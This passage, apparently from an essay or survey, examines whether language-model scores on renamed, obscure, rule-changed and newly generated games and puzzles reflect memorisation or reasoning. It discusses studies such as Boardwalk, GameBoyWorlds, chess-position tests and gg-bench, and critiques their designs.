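Blocksworld illustrates what a model gains by recognising a domain. Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up, a well-known method that always works. To use this method, it only had to match the random strings to the four actions and keep track of many blocks.

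The unrecognised domains are better evidence of generalisation, because Gemini had new tasks and meaningless names, and its traces never mentioned the original domain. It still solved 134 tasks, although 84 of them came from Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan largely repeats the same few actions. A model that works out the pattern once can keep applying it, which takes less search than solving Sokoban. Gemini may also have recognised a domain without naming it.

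Other researchers still use renamed Blocksworld as if models could not recognise it. *AlgoPilot* (2026), a paper on choosing reasoning strategies, includes Mystery Blocksworld among its tests and describes the new names as "preventing direct domain recognition". Those names, which include "attack", "succumb" and "overcome", have been public since 2023. Gemini recognised Blocksworld even when the names were replaced with random strings that it could not have seen before.

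*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* uses numbered placeholders to test whether models can plan from structure alone. But the renamed domain in its published prompt is called "mystery-blocks" and appears below a comment that reads "Blocks planning domain", so a model can identify the domain without deducing anything from its structure.

### From pattern matching to planning

Researchers have interpreted these tests differently as the scores have changed. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues took the collapse of GPT-4's score as strong evidence of pattern matching. In 2024, mostly the same group still described ordinary language models as retrieving approximate answers, but thought that OpenAI had trained o1 to reason approximately. Corrêa and colleagues now conclude that meaningful names help the strongest models plan, but that these models can also plan without them.

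Easier tests cannot explain the change. Corrêa and colleagues used much larger puzzles than the 2023 study, and in their experiment GPT-4.1 failed every renamed task while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231. Although GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, it does not reason at length before answering, unlike the models that kept most of their scores. The researchers think training for reasoning probably explains GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1. The results from o1-preview fit this explanation, though the models also differ in size and training data.

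The newer conclusion is consistent with the older one about GPT-4, which did badly on renamed puzzles even when given the translation. It also applies to some reasoning models more than others, since DeepSeek-R1 solved two-fifths fewer tasks when random strings replaced the names.

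## Comparing well-known games with obscure ones

Strong models often recognise famous games such as tic-tac-toe, and famous puzzles such as Blocksworld, even under new names. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using games that few people have written about, because a model that recognises one still has little to recall. They set the same task, such as writing a program or answering questions, for some familiar games and some obscure ones. If a model does worse on the obscure games, it may have relied on memory for the familiar ones.

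A model may do worse on obscure games because its training data contains less about them, or because those games are harder. To draw a conclusion about memory, an evaluator needs to know that the training data contains much more about one group of games and that the two groups are otherwise about equally difficult.

### Estimating what a model has read

Most developers keep their training data secret, so evaluators have to estimate how familiar a game is to a model, for example by looking at what people have published about it. *GameBench* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on nine games, leaving out any with a published strategy guide or an online forum about playing it better. Well-known games could still qualify under this rule, and the nine include Codenames, a popular party game. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about the games, they found that it had already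 learned the rules, but they could not tell whether its training data also included advice on how to win.

One proposed test of whether a model is already familiar with a game is to give it a strategy guide and measure how much its play improves. The guide should help more with an unfamiliar game, because the model has not already read similar advice.

Audience size is a rougher measure of familiarity. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (2025), GPT-4o was better at predicting how engaging people found video-game footage when the game was popular. It did better on CS:GO, whose audience on the streaming site Twitch peaked at about 1.9 million, than on Corridor 7, which peaked at 195. But it also did poorly on Counter-Strike 1.6, which peaked at about 125,000. The games that were easiest to predict also tended to be fast-paced, so familiarity may not explain the pattern.

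Evaluators can also ask a model what it knows about a game. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed a model such as Gemini screenshots from several collections of games. It named all six games in *LMGAME-BENCH* and none of the 12 new games the researchers had built, but it described how half of the new ones worked. The researchers treat these descriptions as a sign that the model had memorised the rules. For a new game, however, the model more likely inferred them from the picture or from similar games, so a correct description is weaker evidence of familiarity than a correct name.

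For a few open models, researchers can check such estimates against the training data. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) searched the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models and counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. For each type, they used the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned from a random sample of 5,000.

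The table shows how well two estimates matched the order of the real counts. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Estimate | All 2,000 | Most mentioned | Least mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.408 | 0.101 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B's judgement of which of two is more popular | 0.795 | 0.509 | 0.308 |

The correlations in the first column are high in large part because the design left out moderately well-known games. An estimate that separated famous games from obscure ones perfectly, but ranked the games within each group at random, would still have a correlation of about 0.75. Page views may therefore be good enough to divide games into two widely separated groups, but they are almost useless for ranking the obscure ones.

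Wikidata, a public database of facts, gives a worse estimate of how often an entity appears in training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared how often a large set of entities appeared in Wikidata and in OLMo's training data, and found a correlation of only 0.29. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) instead uses a model's internal representations to predict how often a term appeared in its training data, which could help when developers release a model but not its data.

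Even an accurate count of how often a game's name appears can overstate how much text is about the game. "Tron" is also a film and "Amazons" are also mythical warriors, so a search for either word would find much text unrelated to the game. The kind of text also matters, because a model that has to program a game benefits most from existing code, while one that has to play it benefits more from recorded games and advice.

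### Twelve board games in Python

In Boardwalk, Becker and colleagues compared six games they considered popular (tic-tac-toe, peg solitaire, Reversi, Nine Men's Morris, checkers and chess) with six they considered obscure (Ard Ri, Domineering, Tron, Amazons, Kharebga and Unashogi). They thought the obscure games might be a better test of generalisation, since models had probably seen fewer programs for them.

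Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a Python program for every game in three set-ups, all with new names for the games and pieces:

- In the independent set-up, the model received only the rules.
- In the framework set-up, it also received instructions for using the Boardwalk framework, which its program had to follow.
- In the adapted set-up, it received the rules, the instructions and its own independent program, and had to convert that program to the framework.

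This made 36 programs per model, 108 in total. The researchers tested them by hand and recorded seven types of error, such as allowing an illegal move, ending the game wrongly or setting up the wrong board. They counted each type at most once per program. If a program crashed because of an obvious fault, they recorded the error, fixed the fault and tested the rest.

The table shows how many programs had no errors. An unplayable program either would not run or crashed no matter what the player entered.

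| Model | Independent | Framework | Adapted | All error-free programs | Unplayable programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 20 of 36 (55.6%) | 0 of 36 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 36 (33.3%) | 14 of 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 36 (27.8%) | 12 of 36 |

The framework itself caused difficulties. More than half of the independent programs had no errors, compared with about a third of the others. Models often forgot to write the function that determines whose turn is next, and many adapted programs still called functions that existed only in the original version. A failure in these set-ups may therefore have little to do with the game.

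### Popular games did better

Each group of games accounted for 54 programs, so if popularity made no difference, the popular games should have had about half of each kind of result. The popular games had 38.4% of the errors, 55.8% of the error-free programs and 28.0% of the unplayable ones.

These shares do not quite match the totals elsewhere in the paper, which are 139 errors, 42 error-free programs and 26 unplayable ones. For example, no whole number out of 42 gives 55.8%. The shares would match totals of 138, 43 and 25, so the researchers may have classified one program differently in the two calculations. Any counts calculated from the shares are approximate.

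On that basis, the popular games had about 24 error-free programs and seven unplayable ones, while the obscure games had 18 or 19 of each. The difference in error-free programs is small enough to be due to chance. The difference in unplayable programs is larger, but it is weaker evidence than 54 programs per group would suggest. A game that is hard for one model is likely to be hard for the others, so the comparison is closer to six games against six, and a single unusual game can change the result.

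### Harder games or less familiar ones

Popularity does not predict the results for individual games very well. Nine Men's Morris, Ard Ri, Kharebga and Unashogi accounted for 64% of all errors. Three of these are obscure, but Nine Men's Morris is popular, and all nine of its programs had errors. The four easiest games were tic-tac-toe, peg solitaire, Reversi and Domineering, which accounted for 57% of the error-free programs. Domineering is obscure, but Claude programmed it without errors in all three set-ups.

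Rule complexity explains these exceptions better. In Domineering, players take turns laying dominoes on a grid, one player vertically and the other horizontally, and the first who cannot place one loses. Dominoes are never moved or captured once placed, so the program only has to check for pairs of empty squares.

In Nine Men's Morris, Kharebga and Unashogi, players first place their pieces and then try to capture their opponent's. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often wrote programs that ended these games after the first move, because the opponent had no pieces on the board yet. A programmer can make this mistake whether or not the game is well known, but two of these three games were in the obscure group, so the mistake would have made obscure games look harder even if familiarity had no effect.

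Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need to measure how hard each game is to express in code, and that they did not do this. An evaluator could start by comparing games by the length of a correct program, or by the number of different pieces and special rules, then pair each popular game with an obscure one of similar complexity.

The researchers also classed games as popular or obscure by their own judgement, so the division is uncertain. Domineering and Amazons are standard examples in the mathematical study of games, and programmers have written software to play both, so the models may have seen more code for them than for Kharebga. If so, Domineering's good results are less of an exception, and memory is a better explanation than it first appeared.

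The new names make the results even harder to interpret. Memorised knowledge of the popular games could have contributed to the gap only if the models recognised those games despite their new names. Otherwise, the gap must have another cause. The researchers did not record how often the models recognised a game. Separating the effects of names and popularity would require programs for both groups of games under both original and new names.

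The existing programs could still help show whether memory explains the gap. A model that remembered a finished chess program could reproduce most of it in the independent set-up, but would have to reorganise it for the framework. If memory is the explanation, popular games should have their largest advantage among the independent programs. The paper does not break down the results this way, but the researchers have published all the code, so someone else could.

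In *Usando LLMs para Programar Jogos de Tabuleiro e Variações* ("Using LLMs to Program Board Games and Variations"), Becker, Rossato and Tavares (2025) later proposed giving the same three models the real names of the six popular games but no rules. They expected high success rates because the models would essentially be reproducing programs from their training data. Comparing the results with Boardwalk's would not isolate the effect of the names, since the new prompts also omit the rules.

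The researchers first asked each of the three models to describe the rules of each game, and every answer was correct. This included Nine Men's Morris, which none of the models had programmed without errors in Boardwalk. Being able to describe the rules was evidently not enough to overcome the difficulty of representing the game's board and its two phases.

### Official and fan-made Pokémon games

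*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) matches familiar and obscure games more closely. It compares two official Pokémon games with fan-made modifications of them, Red with Brown and Crystal with Prism. Each pair has similar controls, vocabulary and goals, but the fan-made games have new maps, characters and stories. People have been writing about the official games for decades, and have written much less about the fan-made ones.

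The researchers wrote 100 questions about each game, all on facts a player needs to progress. One question was which badge the player receives for defeating Brock in Red (the Boulder Badge), and another was which tunnel the player must take from eastern Mt. Boulder in Brown (the Rijon Tunnel). The models answered each question separately, without searching the web. People marked the answers and gave no credit for partly correct ones.

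| Game | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 100% | 97% | 92% | 60% |
| Crystal (official) | 100% | 93% | 94% | 61% |
| Brown (fan-made) | 29% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| Prism (fan-made) | 29% | 16% | 15% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 200 questions about the official games correctly, but only 58 of the 200 about the fan-made ones. Complexity is a much less plausible alternative explanation here than in Boardwalk, because a model cannot work out the name of a tunnel by reasoning and has to remember it or guess.

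The questions were not perfectly matched, because the researchers based those for Brown on their own notes from playing the game and the rest on published walkthroughs. If this had made the Brown questions unusually hard, the models should have scored much higher on Prism. Two of them did score eight points higher, but every model still scored at least 44 points lower on Prism than on the official games.

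Some questions also draw on knowledge of the whole series. One question about Crystal asks which move lets the player cross water, and the answer, Surf, is the same in many Pokémon games. This probably raised scores on the official games a little, and it may also have raised scores on the fan-made games, which keep many of the series' conventions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 29% on the fan-made games therefore does not mean that its training text described 29% of what happens in them.

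Familiar games can also exaggerate the differences between models. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 95% of the questions on the two famous official games and Gemma 4 31B answered 60.5%, but both answered 12% on the obscure fan-made ones. Claude's lead came from knowing more about the famous games.

### Knowing about a game and playing it

These questions measure knowledge about a game, not skill at it. Gemma 4 31B answered about 60% of the questions on Red and Crystal, but when Ashok and colleagues gave it short tasks in the same games, such as catching a Pokémon by fishing, it completed 39% in Red and 36% in Crystal. Models often failed such tasks because they misjudged where things were on the screen or did not line up their character correctly, and knowing the story does not help with either.

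Prior knowledge of a game can still help a model plan. The researchers built an agent, a program that lets a model act in the game and keep notes, and ran it with Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the first screen of Pokémon Red, the agent planned to leave Pallet Town to trigger a scene with Professor Oak, although nothing on the screen indicated that this would happen. Within 100 rounds of planning and acting, it had obtained its first Pokémon, beaten its rival and reached the next city.

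In Pokémon Brown, the same agent never left the starting town or obtained a Pokémon. The comparison exaggerates the effect of memory, because the two games begin differently. In Red, the player gets a first Pokémon in the starting town, but in Brown must walk to a neighbouring town to meet the professor, so an agent with no knowledge of either game might also do better in Red. The plan to find Professor Oak is stronger evidence of recall than the difference in progress.

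*FlashAdventure* (2025), a collection of 34 browser adventure games, provides more evidence that a model's knowledge of a game can differ from its ability to play it. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten questions about five of the games. GPT-4o gave partly correct answers to three, and Claude answered none correctly. In a Sherlock Holmes game, for example, GPT-4o correctly identified a boy in the street and the player's need for a newspaper, but it did not identify the boy as the seller.

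The researchers then checked whether the models acted correctly when the same situations came up in play. In Camping Room Escape, GPT-4o had partly described a tent that the player can enter, but did not use it in the game. More often, a model acted correctly after failing the questions. Claude reached seven of the ten situations and acted correctly in four, although it had failed all the questions about them. It probably worked out what to do from the screen.

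GPT-4o also made less progress overall, completing 4.6% of the milestones compared with Claude's 6.6% when both used the same software to control the games, and neither finished a game. The paper describes this as a gap between knowing and doing. The tent example supports that description, but the overall scores add little support, because partial knowledge of three details could hardly raise an average across 34 games.

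A better test is to give a model the missing knowledge. With hints from a walkthrough of the Sherlock Holmes game, Claude completed every milestone in 758 steps, compared with one milestone in 1,000 steps without hints. In Computer Office Escape, however, it failed to reach the first milestone even with hints, because it could not match the visual patterns that open the locks.

Costarelli and colleagues proposed a strategy-guide test, in which they would expect a guide to help little if a model already knew the game. However, the hints for Computer Office Escape made no difference to a model that was playing it very badly. A small improvement can therefore mean that the model has nothing left to learn from the guide or that it cannot carry out the advice. To tell which, an evaluator also has to look at how well the model played without the guide.

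## Rare positions, changed rules and newly written games

Few obscure games match a famous one in difficulty, so some evaluators create their own unfamiliar tasks. They set up chess positions that nobody has reached, change one of the rules, or write a new game. These methods can still work when a model recognises the game, because past writing about chess offers limited help with a position or rule that nobody has written about. As with obscure games, though, the new task may be harder as well as less familiar.

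### Three groups of chess positions

Pleiss and colleagues tested models on their three groups of chess positions, with 500 in each:

- Opening positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players.
- Random-move positions arise after each side has made ten random legal moves, and none of them is in the database.
- Scattered positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

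The models received each position as a line of text in a standard chess code and had to name the best move, with a reason of at most three sentences. Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, then valued the position before and after the move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The centipawn loss of a move is

loss = min(1000, max(0, value before − value after)),

with both values taken from the mover's side. The best move loses nothing, and giving away a pawn costs about 100. An illegal move costs the full 1,000, the same as losing to checkmate. As a baseline, the researchers used a random player that picks any legal move with equal probability.

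The table gives the average centipawn loss, so lower numbers are better. Most of the GPT figures are calculated from averages and percentage changes in the paper.

| Model | Opening | Random-move | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 584 | 852 | 987 |
| GPT-4o | 171 | 552 | 898 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
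| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 35 | 434 | 830 |

The researchers tested the GPT models in autumn 2025 and the other two in March 2026. Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar, and illegal moves accounted for much of the decline. Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in opening positions to 51.6% in scattered ones, and Claude's from 2.2% to 72.0%. Claude's 72.0% is partly an effect of the set-up. The model often began by reasoning in plain text, against its instructions, and 40% of its answers to scattered positions hit a length limit. Without those answers, its rate was 54.3%.

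GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o lost more than the random player in every group, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did so everywhere except in opening positions. This comparison is harsh on the models because the random player chooses from a list of legal moves and so never incurs the 1,000-point penalty for an illegal one. When Pleiss and colleagues left out illegal moves, GPT-5's loss in opening positions was about a quarter of the random player's, but in scattered positions none of the three GPT models beat the random player without extra reasoning. Leaving out illegal moves also means that the models' averages cover different positions from the random player's, since the models tended to fail where the king was in check and those positions dropped out of their average.

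### The effect of reasoning

Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's loss by 77% in opening positions, 85% in random-move positions and 65% in scattered ones. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in random-move positions, but about 12% of its moves in scattered positions were illegal. It used more tokens as positions became less familiar, from about 3,400 for an opening position to 11,800 for a random-move position and 17,000 for a scattered one.

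Pleiss and colleagues divide each percentage reduction in loss by the number of tokens used. Per 1,000 tokens, the loss fell by 22.5% in opening positions, 7.2% in random-move positions and 3.8% in scattered positions, and they conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. The calculation cannot support this conclusion because no reduction can exceed 100%, so using more tokens lowers the highest possible score. A model that used 11,800 tokens and played every random-move position perfectly would score only 8.5% per 1,000 tokens. GPT-5's largest percentage improvement was in random-move positions, none of which appears in the database.

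The paper also summarises each model with a ratio:

R = average result on unfamiliar positions / average result on familiar positions.

A ratio of 1 means the model does equally well on both. Centipawn loss is higher when moves are worse, so a model that plays worse in unfamiliar positions has a ratio above 1. With a measure where higher is better, such as the share of legal moves, the same weakness would give a ratio below 1.

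Whether more reasoning widens or narrows the gap between scattered and opening positions can depend on the measure. With more reasoning, the ratio of GPT-5's centipawn loss in scattered positions to its loss in opening ones rose from 16 to 25, which the paper describes as a widening gap. But the gap in the share of legal moves narrowed in a check that used a second way of writing moves. With minimal reasoning, 35.0% of GPT-5's moves were legal in scattered positions and 97.0% in opening ones, a ratio of 0.36. With moderate reasoning, the shares were 87.6% and 100%, a ratio of 0.88.

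The ratio of losses rose because GPT-5 became almost perfect in the openings, where its loss, the denominator, fell from 51 to 12. Losses are also capped at 1,000, so a model that loses 51 in the openings cannot have a ratio above about 19. GPT-3.5 has the ratio closest to 1, about 1.7, because it played badly everywhere. Pleiss and colleagues warn that the ratio is meaningful only if the model beats random play on familiar positions, which GPT-3.5 did not.

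### Whether scattered positions are harder

Scattered positions are less familiar than opening positions, and the player to move is also in check far more often, in 54% of them compared with 0.4% of opening positions. A player in check must end the threat to the king, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in scattered positions were made while in check.

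Even in positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in the random-move group to 51.7% in the scattered group, so check does not fully explain the increase. For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the rate in positions without check rose only from zero to 0.9%, or about two positions out of 230. Almost all of that model's remaining illegal moves involved check.

Pleiss and colleagues accept that unfamiliar positions may also be harder to play well, and that their study cannot fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. They put more weight on illegal moves because the rules are the same in every position and checking a move is a fixed procedure. A player who knows the rules should therefore become slower in a strange position without breaking them. They cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for double checks in an unfamiliar notation. Both groups took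 longer but made errors less than 1% of the time.

This is a good argument that something goes wrong when a model breaks rules it has learned, but it gives weaker support for unfamiliarity as the cause, because the same rules can take more work to apply in some positions than in others. Most natural-looking moves in an opening are legal, whereas a player in check has to trace the attack on the king and test each reply against it. The experiment with people changed the notation but not the kind of position, so it is closer to a test of renaming.

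The chess program Leela Chess Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, gives a rough idea of how much harder the positions are. Its average loss ranged from 3.9 in its best group to 53.7 in its worst, presumably the opening and scattered groups. If so, Leela also lost about 14 times as much in scattered positions as in opening positions, even though it had no human games to recall. Scattered positions may be unfamiliar to Leela as well, since games that begin from the normal starting position rarely lead to anything like them. But Leela never made an illegal move. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) similarly found that a small neural network trained on chess kept choosing valid moves in positions far from its training data. Not every system trained on ordinary games therefore breaks the rules in strange positions.

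Rare positions have an advantage over renaming because the pieces keep their names and the rules stay as the model learned them. The model has nothing to translate and cannot fail by losing track of a strange name. However, the difficulty is not controlled. The random-move group is the better compromise, because only 3.4% of its positions are in check and nearly all the pieces are still on the board. Even there, random play leaves pieces undefended, so an oversight does more damage than it would in a quiet opening.

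### Chess with one rule changed

An evaluator can also change a rule so that answers based on the usual rule are wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked models whether a sequence of four opening moves was legal. Moving a knight to f3, a common first move for White in ordinary chess, is illegal after the swap because the nearest knight starts on f1 and can go only to e3 or g3.

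Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4, told to think step by step, scored 87.8% on ordinary chess and 53.6% after the swap, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and PaLM-2 scored no more than about 60% even on ordinary chess, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of the swap.

To check whether the models had understood the change, Wu and colleagues also asked them where the knights and bishops now started. GPT-4 answered every question correctly. It had evidently understood the new set-up but could not use it to follow a game. This check is useful in any test with changed rules because it distinguishes a model that ignored the instruction from one that failed to apply it.

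The swap leaves the pieces and the number of moves the same, so the two chess tasks look about equally hard. Other rule changes are less well balanced. In the card game SET, each card has a colour, shape, shading and number, and three cards form a set if each attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. Wu and colleagues changed the rule for number so that exactly two of the cards had to match. When they gave GPT-4 two cards and asked it to find the third on the table, its score fell from 100% to 61%. Only one card can complete the set under the original rule, but two different cards can under the new one, so the model has to check which of them is on the table. This longer search may partly explain the lower score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always match the difficulty of the two versions, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not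 exist.

These results are for models from 2023. Co and Konuganti, in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and GPT-5.4. In atomic chess, a capture sets off an explosion that removes the capturing piece and most pieces around it. Taking a rook with the queen is usually an excellent move in ordinary chess, but in atomic chess the player also loses the queen.

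Co and Konuganti took 100 positions from ordinary games and 100 from atomic games, and had the models play each position under both sets of rules. The average move reduced the player's chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary rules. This gap shrank when the models reasoned more, but it did not disappear.

Using the same position under both sets of rules is better than comparing different positions, because the pieces, squares and notation stay the same. But the researchers chose positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a disastrous mistake in atomic chess. This makes the test good at catching habits carried over from ordinary chess, but it also means the ratio is probably larger than it would be for typical atomic positions. Blundering by playing the best ordinary move would be a direct sign of memorisation, while other blunders may only reflect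 difficulty calculating explosions.

*Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* reports the same range of ratios and also examines the models' reasoning traces. In some of them, a model recognised that a move was bad under atomic rules but played it anyway, much as GPT-4 understood the rule for the swapped pieces but did not act on it consistently.

Unlike renaming, changing a rule forces the model to use the rules it has been given, even if it recognises the game. Renaming keeps the best moves the same, but a rule change may alter them and make the game easier or harder. A difference between the model's scores on the original and changed games may therefore reflect both habits from the original game and a difference in difficulty.

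### Games written by models

A newly written game has no familiar original. Writing many games by hand is slow, so for *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 two-player games, with rules in English and working code, for $1,162. Automatic checks removed games that crashed, never ended or showed no clear difference between stronger and weaker players. The remaining 126 games form a test called gg-bench.

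For each game, the researchers trained programs by having them play against themselves. The language models then played against one of these programs, chosen so that another trained program could beat it. On average, the stronger programs won 91% of their games against these opponents. Each language model played every game 30 times and was given the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves.

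| Model | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| o1 | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% |
| o3-mini | 31.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% |

The three models that reason at length before answering won three to five times as often as the others. The lead of o1 over DeepSeek-R1 is within the margin of error, even though o1 wrote the games and might have had an advantage in them.

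The scores do not show how much the games' novelty lowered the models' performance. To measure that, an evaluator would also need to test the models on familiar games of the same difficulty, against equally strong opponents. A renamed game comes with such a comparison, the original game, but a new game has no equivalent.

Later results from a different test suggest that a strong model can play unfamiliar games well once it knows the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) has 70 games whose rules the player must normally discover. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the games without the rules and 69 with a short description of the rules.

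### How new a new game is

A model asked to write a new game may reproduce an existing one. When Verma and colleagues repeated the process with GPT-4o, only ten of its 1,000 games passed the checks, and eight of those were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe. The games o1 wrote are more varied. The researchers compared the code of these games using a plagiarism detector that scores identical programs as 1. The typical game's closest match within the collection scored 0.41, compared with 0.72 for known cases of plagiarism.

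That comparison can detect copied code among the new games, but not whether a game already exists elsewhere under another name. In Isolation, one of the 126, players take turns claiming squares in a row of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one already taken. A player wins by leaving the opponent without a move. The game is equivalent to a form of Dawson's chess, which mathematicians solved in the 1950s. With 13 squares, the first player can win by claiming the middle square and then answering every move with its mirror image on the other side. Mirroring is a standard trick in many games, so a model could win Isolation with a remembered strategy even if it had never seen the game.

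Lin and colleagues took more trouble to make their games new. Before releasing OmniGameArena in June 2026, they searched the web for the names, instructions, rules and scoring events of its 12 video games and made sure that none of them appeared. Their screenshot test, which asked a model to name and explain each game, also covered two other older collections, BALROG and ORAK:

| Collection | Games the model named | Games whose workings it described |
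|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 66.7% | 100% |
| LMGAME-BENCH | 100% | 100% |
| ORAK | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 0% | 50% |

The zero was almost guaranteed, because the model could not have learned names that nobody had published. The test is more informative about the older games, which the model usually recognised. The new games include a side-scrolling platform game, a survival shooter and a race to deliver orders. These are familiar types, so a model can apply general knowledge, such as the need to jump over gaps.

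The best scores in the seven single-player games, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.20 in a three-dimensional obstacle course to 0.84 in a search for hidden triggers. Four models each had the top score in at least one game. Because the games run in real time and the models see only images, a low score may reflect poor vision or slow reactions rather than difficulty with a new game.

New games also bring new mistakes in the rules, because players have not had years to find the gaps as they have with famous games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) checked the rulebooks of 50 generated games against their code and found wording problems in 34 rulebooks and one fault in the code, which affected about 1% of matches. When the researchers replayed 542 matches with corrected rules, the models made the same decision between 84% and 94% of the time, only slightly less often than they do when the rules are unchanged.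 The unclear wording therefore had little effect in that collection, but evaluators cannot assume this without checking.

Discarding unsuitable games can also affect the scores. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) began with more than 2,000 games proposed by GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and kept 474. The games it dropped included those with a success rate above 90% or below 10%. This makes differences between models easier to see, but it also removes the new games that models found easy, so the average score on the remaining games cannot show how well models do on new games in general.

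### Keeping part of the game private

A new game stops being new once its rules and code are online. Verma and colleagues suggest generating a fresh set of games when this happens. In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) instead publish the program that runs their game but keep the 30 cards used for testing private. Their test, TCG-Bench, uses a new card game in the style of Magic: The Gathering, in which players use cards to reduce an opponent's ten life points to zero.

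The opponent chooses each move by playing out random continuations and picking the move that wins most often. More continuations make it stronger, so the researchers can keep the test difficult as models improve. The 17 models they tested had an average win rate of 35.8% when the opponent tried one continuation per move, 13.1% when it tried five and 2.5% when it tried 1,000.

To see how much exposure to a game might help, the researchers trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary texts. Its win rate against the five-continuation opponent rose from 16% to 30%. The researchers attribute this to contamination, and the result does show that a model can benefit from a game's data without having seen the exact test games. But some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the right format. The test replaces any unreadable answer with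 a random move, and a more lenient parser raised the win rate of another model, Qwen3-235B, from about 20% to 33% against a weaker opponent. Training a second copy of SmolLM3-3B on the same number of correctly formatted but random moves would separate the two effects.

Alrashed and colleagues plan to replace the private cards if they leak, and to leave the rest of the game unchanged. They expect old and new scores to remain comparable, but their own results make this doubtful. With the same rules, opponent and answer format, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of its games with the private cards and 19% with a set the researchers released publicly. A replacement set could change the scores just as much. The researchers would have to test the same models on the old and new sets to measure the difference.

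Private cards also become less private when an evaluator uses them to test a commercial model. The model has to read what its cards do in order to play, so the evaluator must send the descriptions to the developer's computers. The developer may never look at them or train on them, but the evaluator has to trust that it won't.

### Hiding the game from the public

The research group Epoch AI goes further in *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) by keeping the game secret. It contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move. The model receives each position as text and submits a move. Epoch AI does not publish the instructions, sample positions or transcripts, because any of them could reveal the game.

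Its sister test, Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, also has 100 newly generated positions, but everyone knows the game is chess. A developer who wanted a better score could train a model on millions of chess puzzles without seeing the test. Keeping the game secret makes such training difficult.

Epoch AI keeps the game in its mystery puzzles secret from developers and the public, whereas renaming is meant to hide a game from the model. The model is still given each position in the mystery puzzles, so it may recognise the game at once and use what it learned about it in training. A high score is therefore good evidence that nobody trained the model specifically for the test, but weak evidence that it reasoned without help from memory.

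Because the game is secret, outsiders also can't judge how familiar it is, how far the variant departs from the original, or whether the instructions are clear. They can still learn something by comparing models. If one model ranked much higher on the chess puzzles than on the mystery puzzles, its developer might have trained it heavily on chess, or it might just be worse at the other game.

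## Why a lower score after renaming need not mean memorisation

Renaming keeps a game's rules and best moves the same, so a drop in a model's score can look like proof that the model was relying on memory. As Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues point out in *ALIAS* (2026), this reading assumes that the renamed task is as hard as the original. New names leave a game as hard to win but can make its rules harder to follow. A model may lose marks for several reasons:

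| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The model no longer recalls the game | Without the word "chess", it doesn't connect the position with openings it has read about |
| The names have lost useful meaning | "Capture" tells a reader roughly what a move does, but "act3" does not |
| The new names mislead | A move called "retreat" takes a piece forward |
| The new names are hard to track | The model confuses "term12" with "term13", or miscopies a long string |
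| The answer runs out of tokens | The model reaches its limit while still working out what the names mean |
| The marking depends on names | A correct program fails because the test looks for a name that the model never received |

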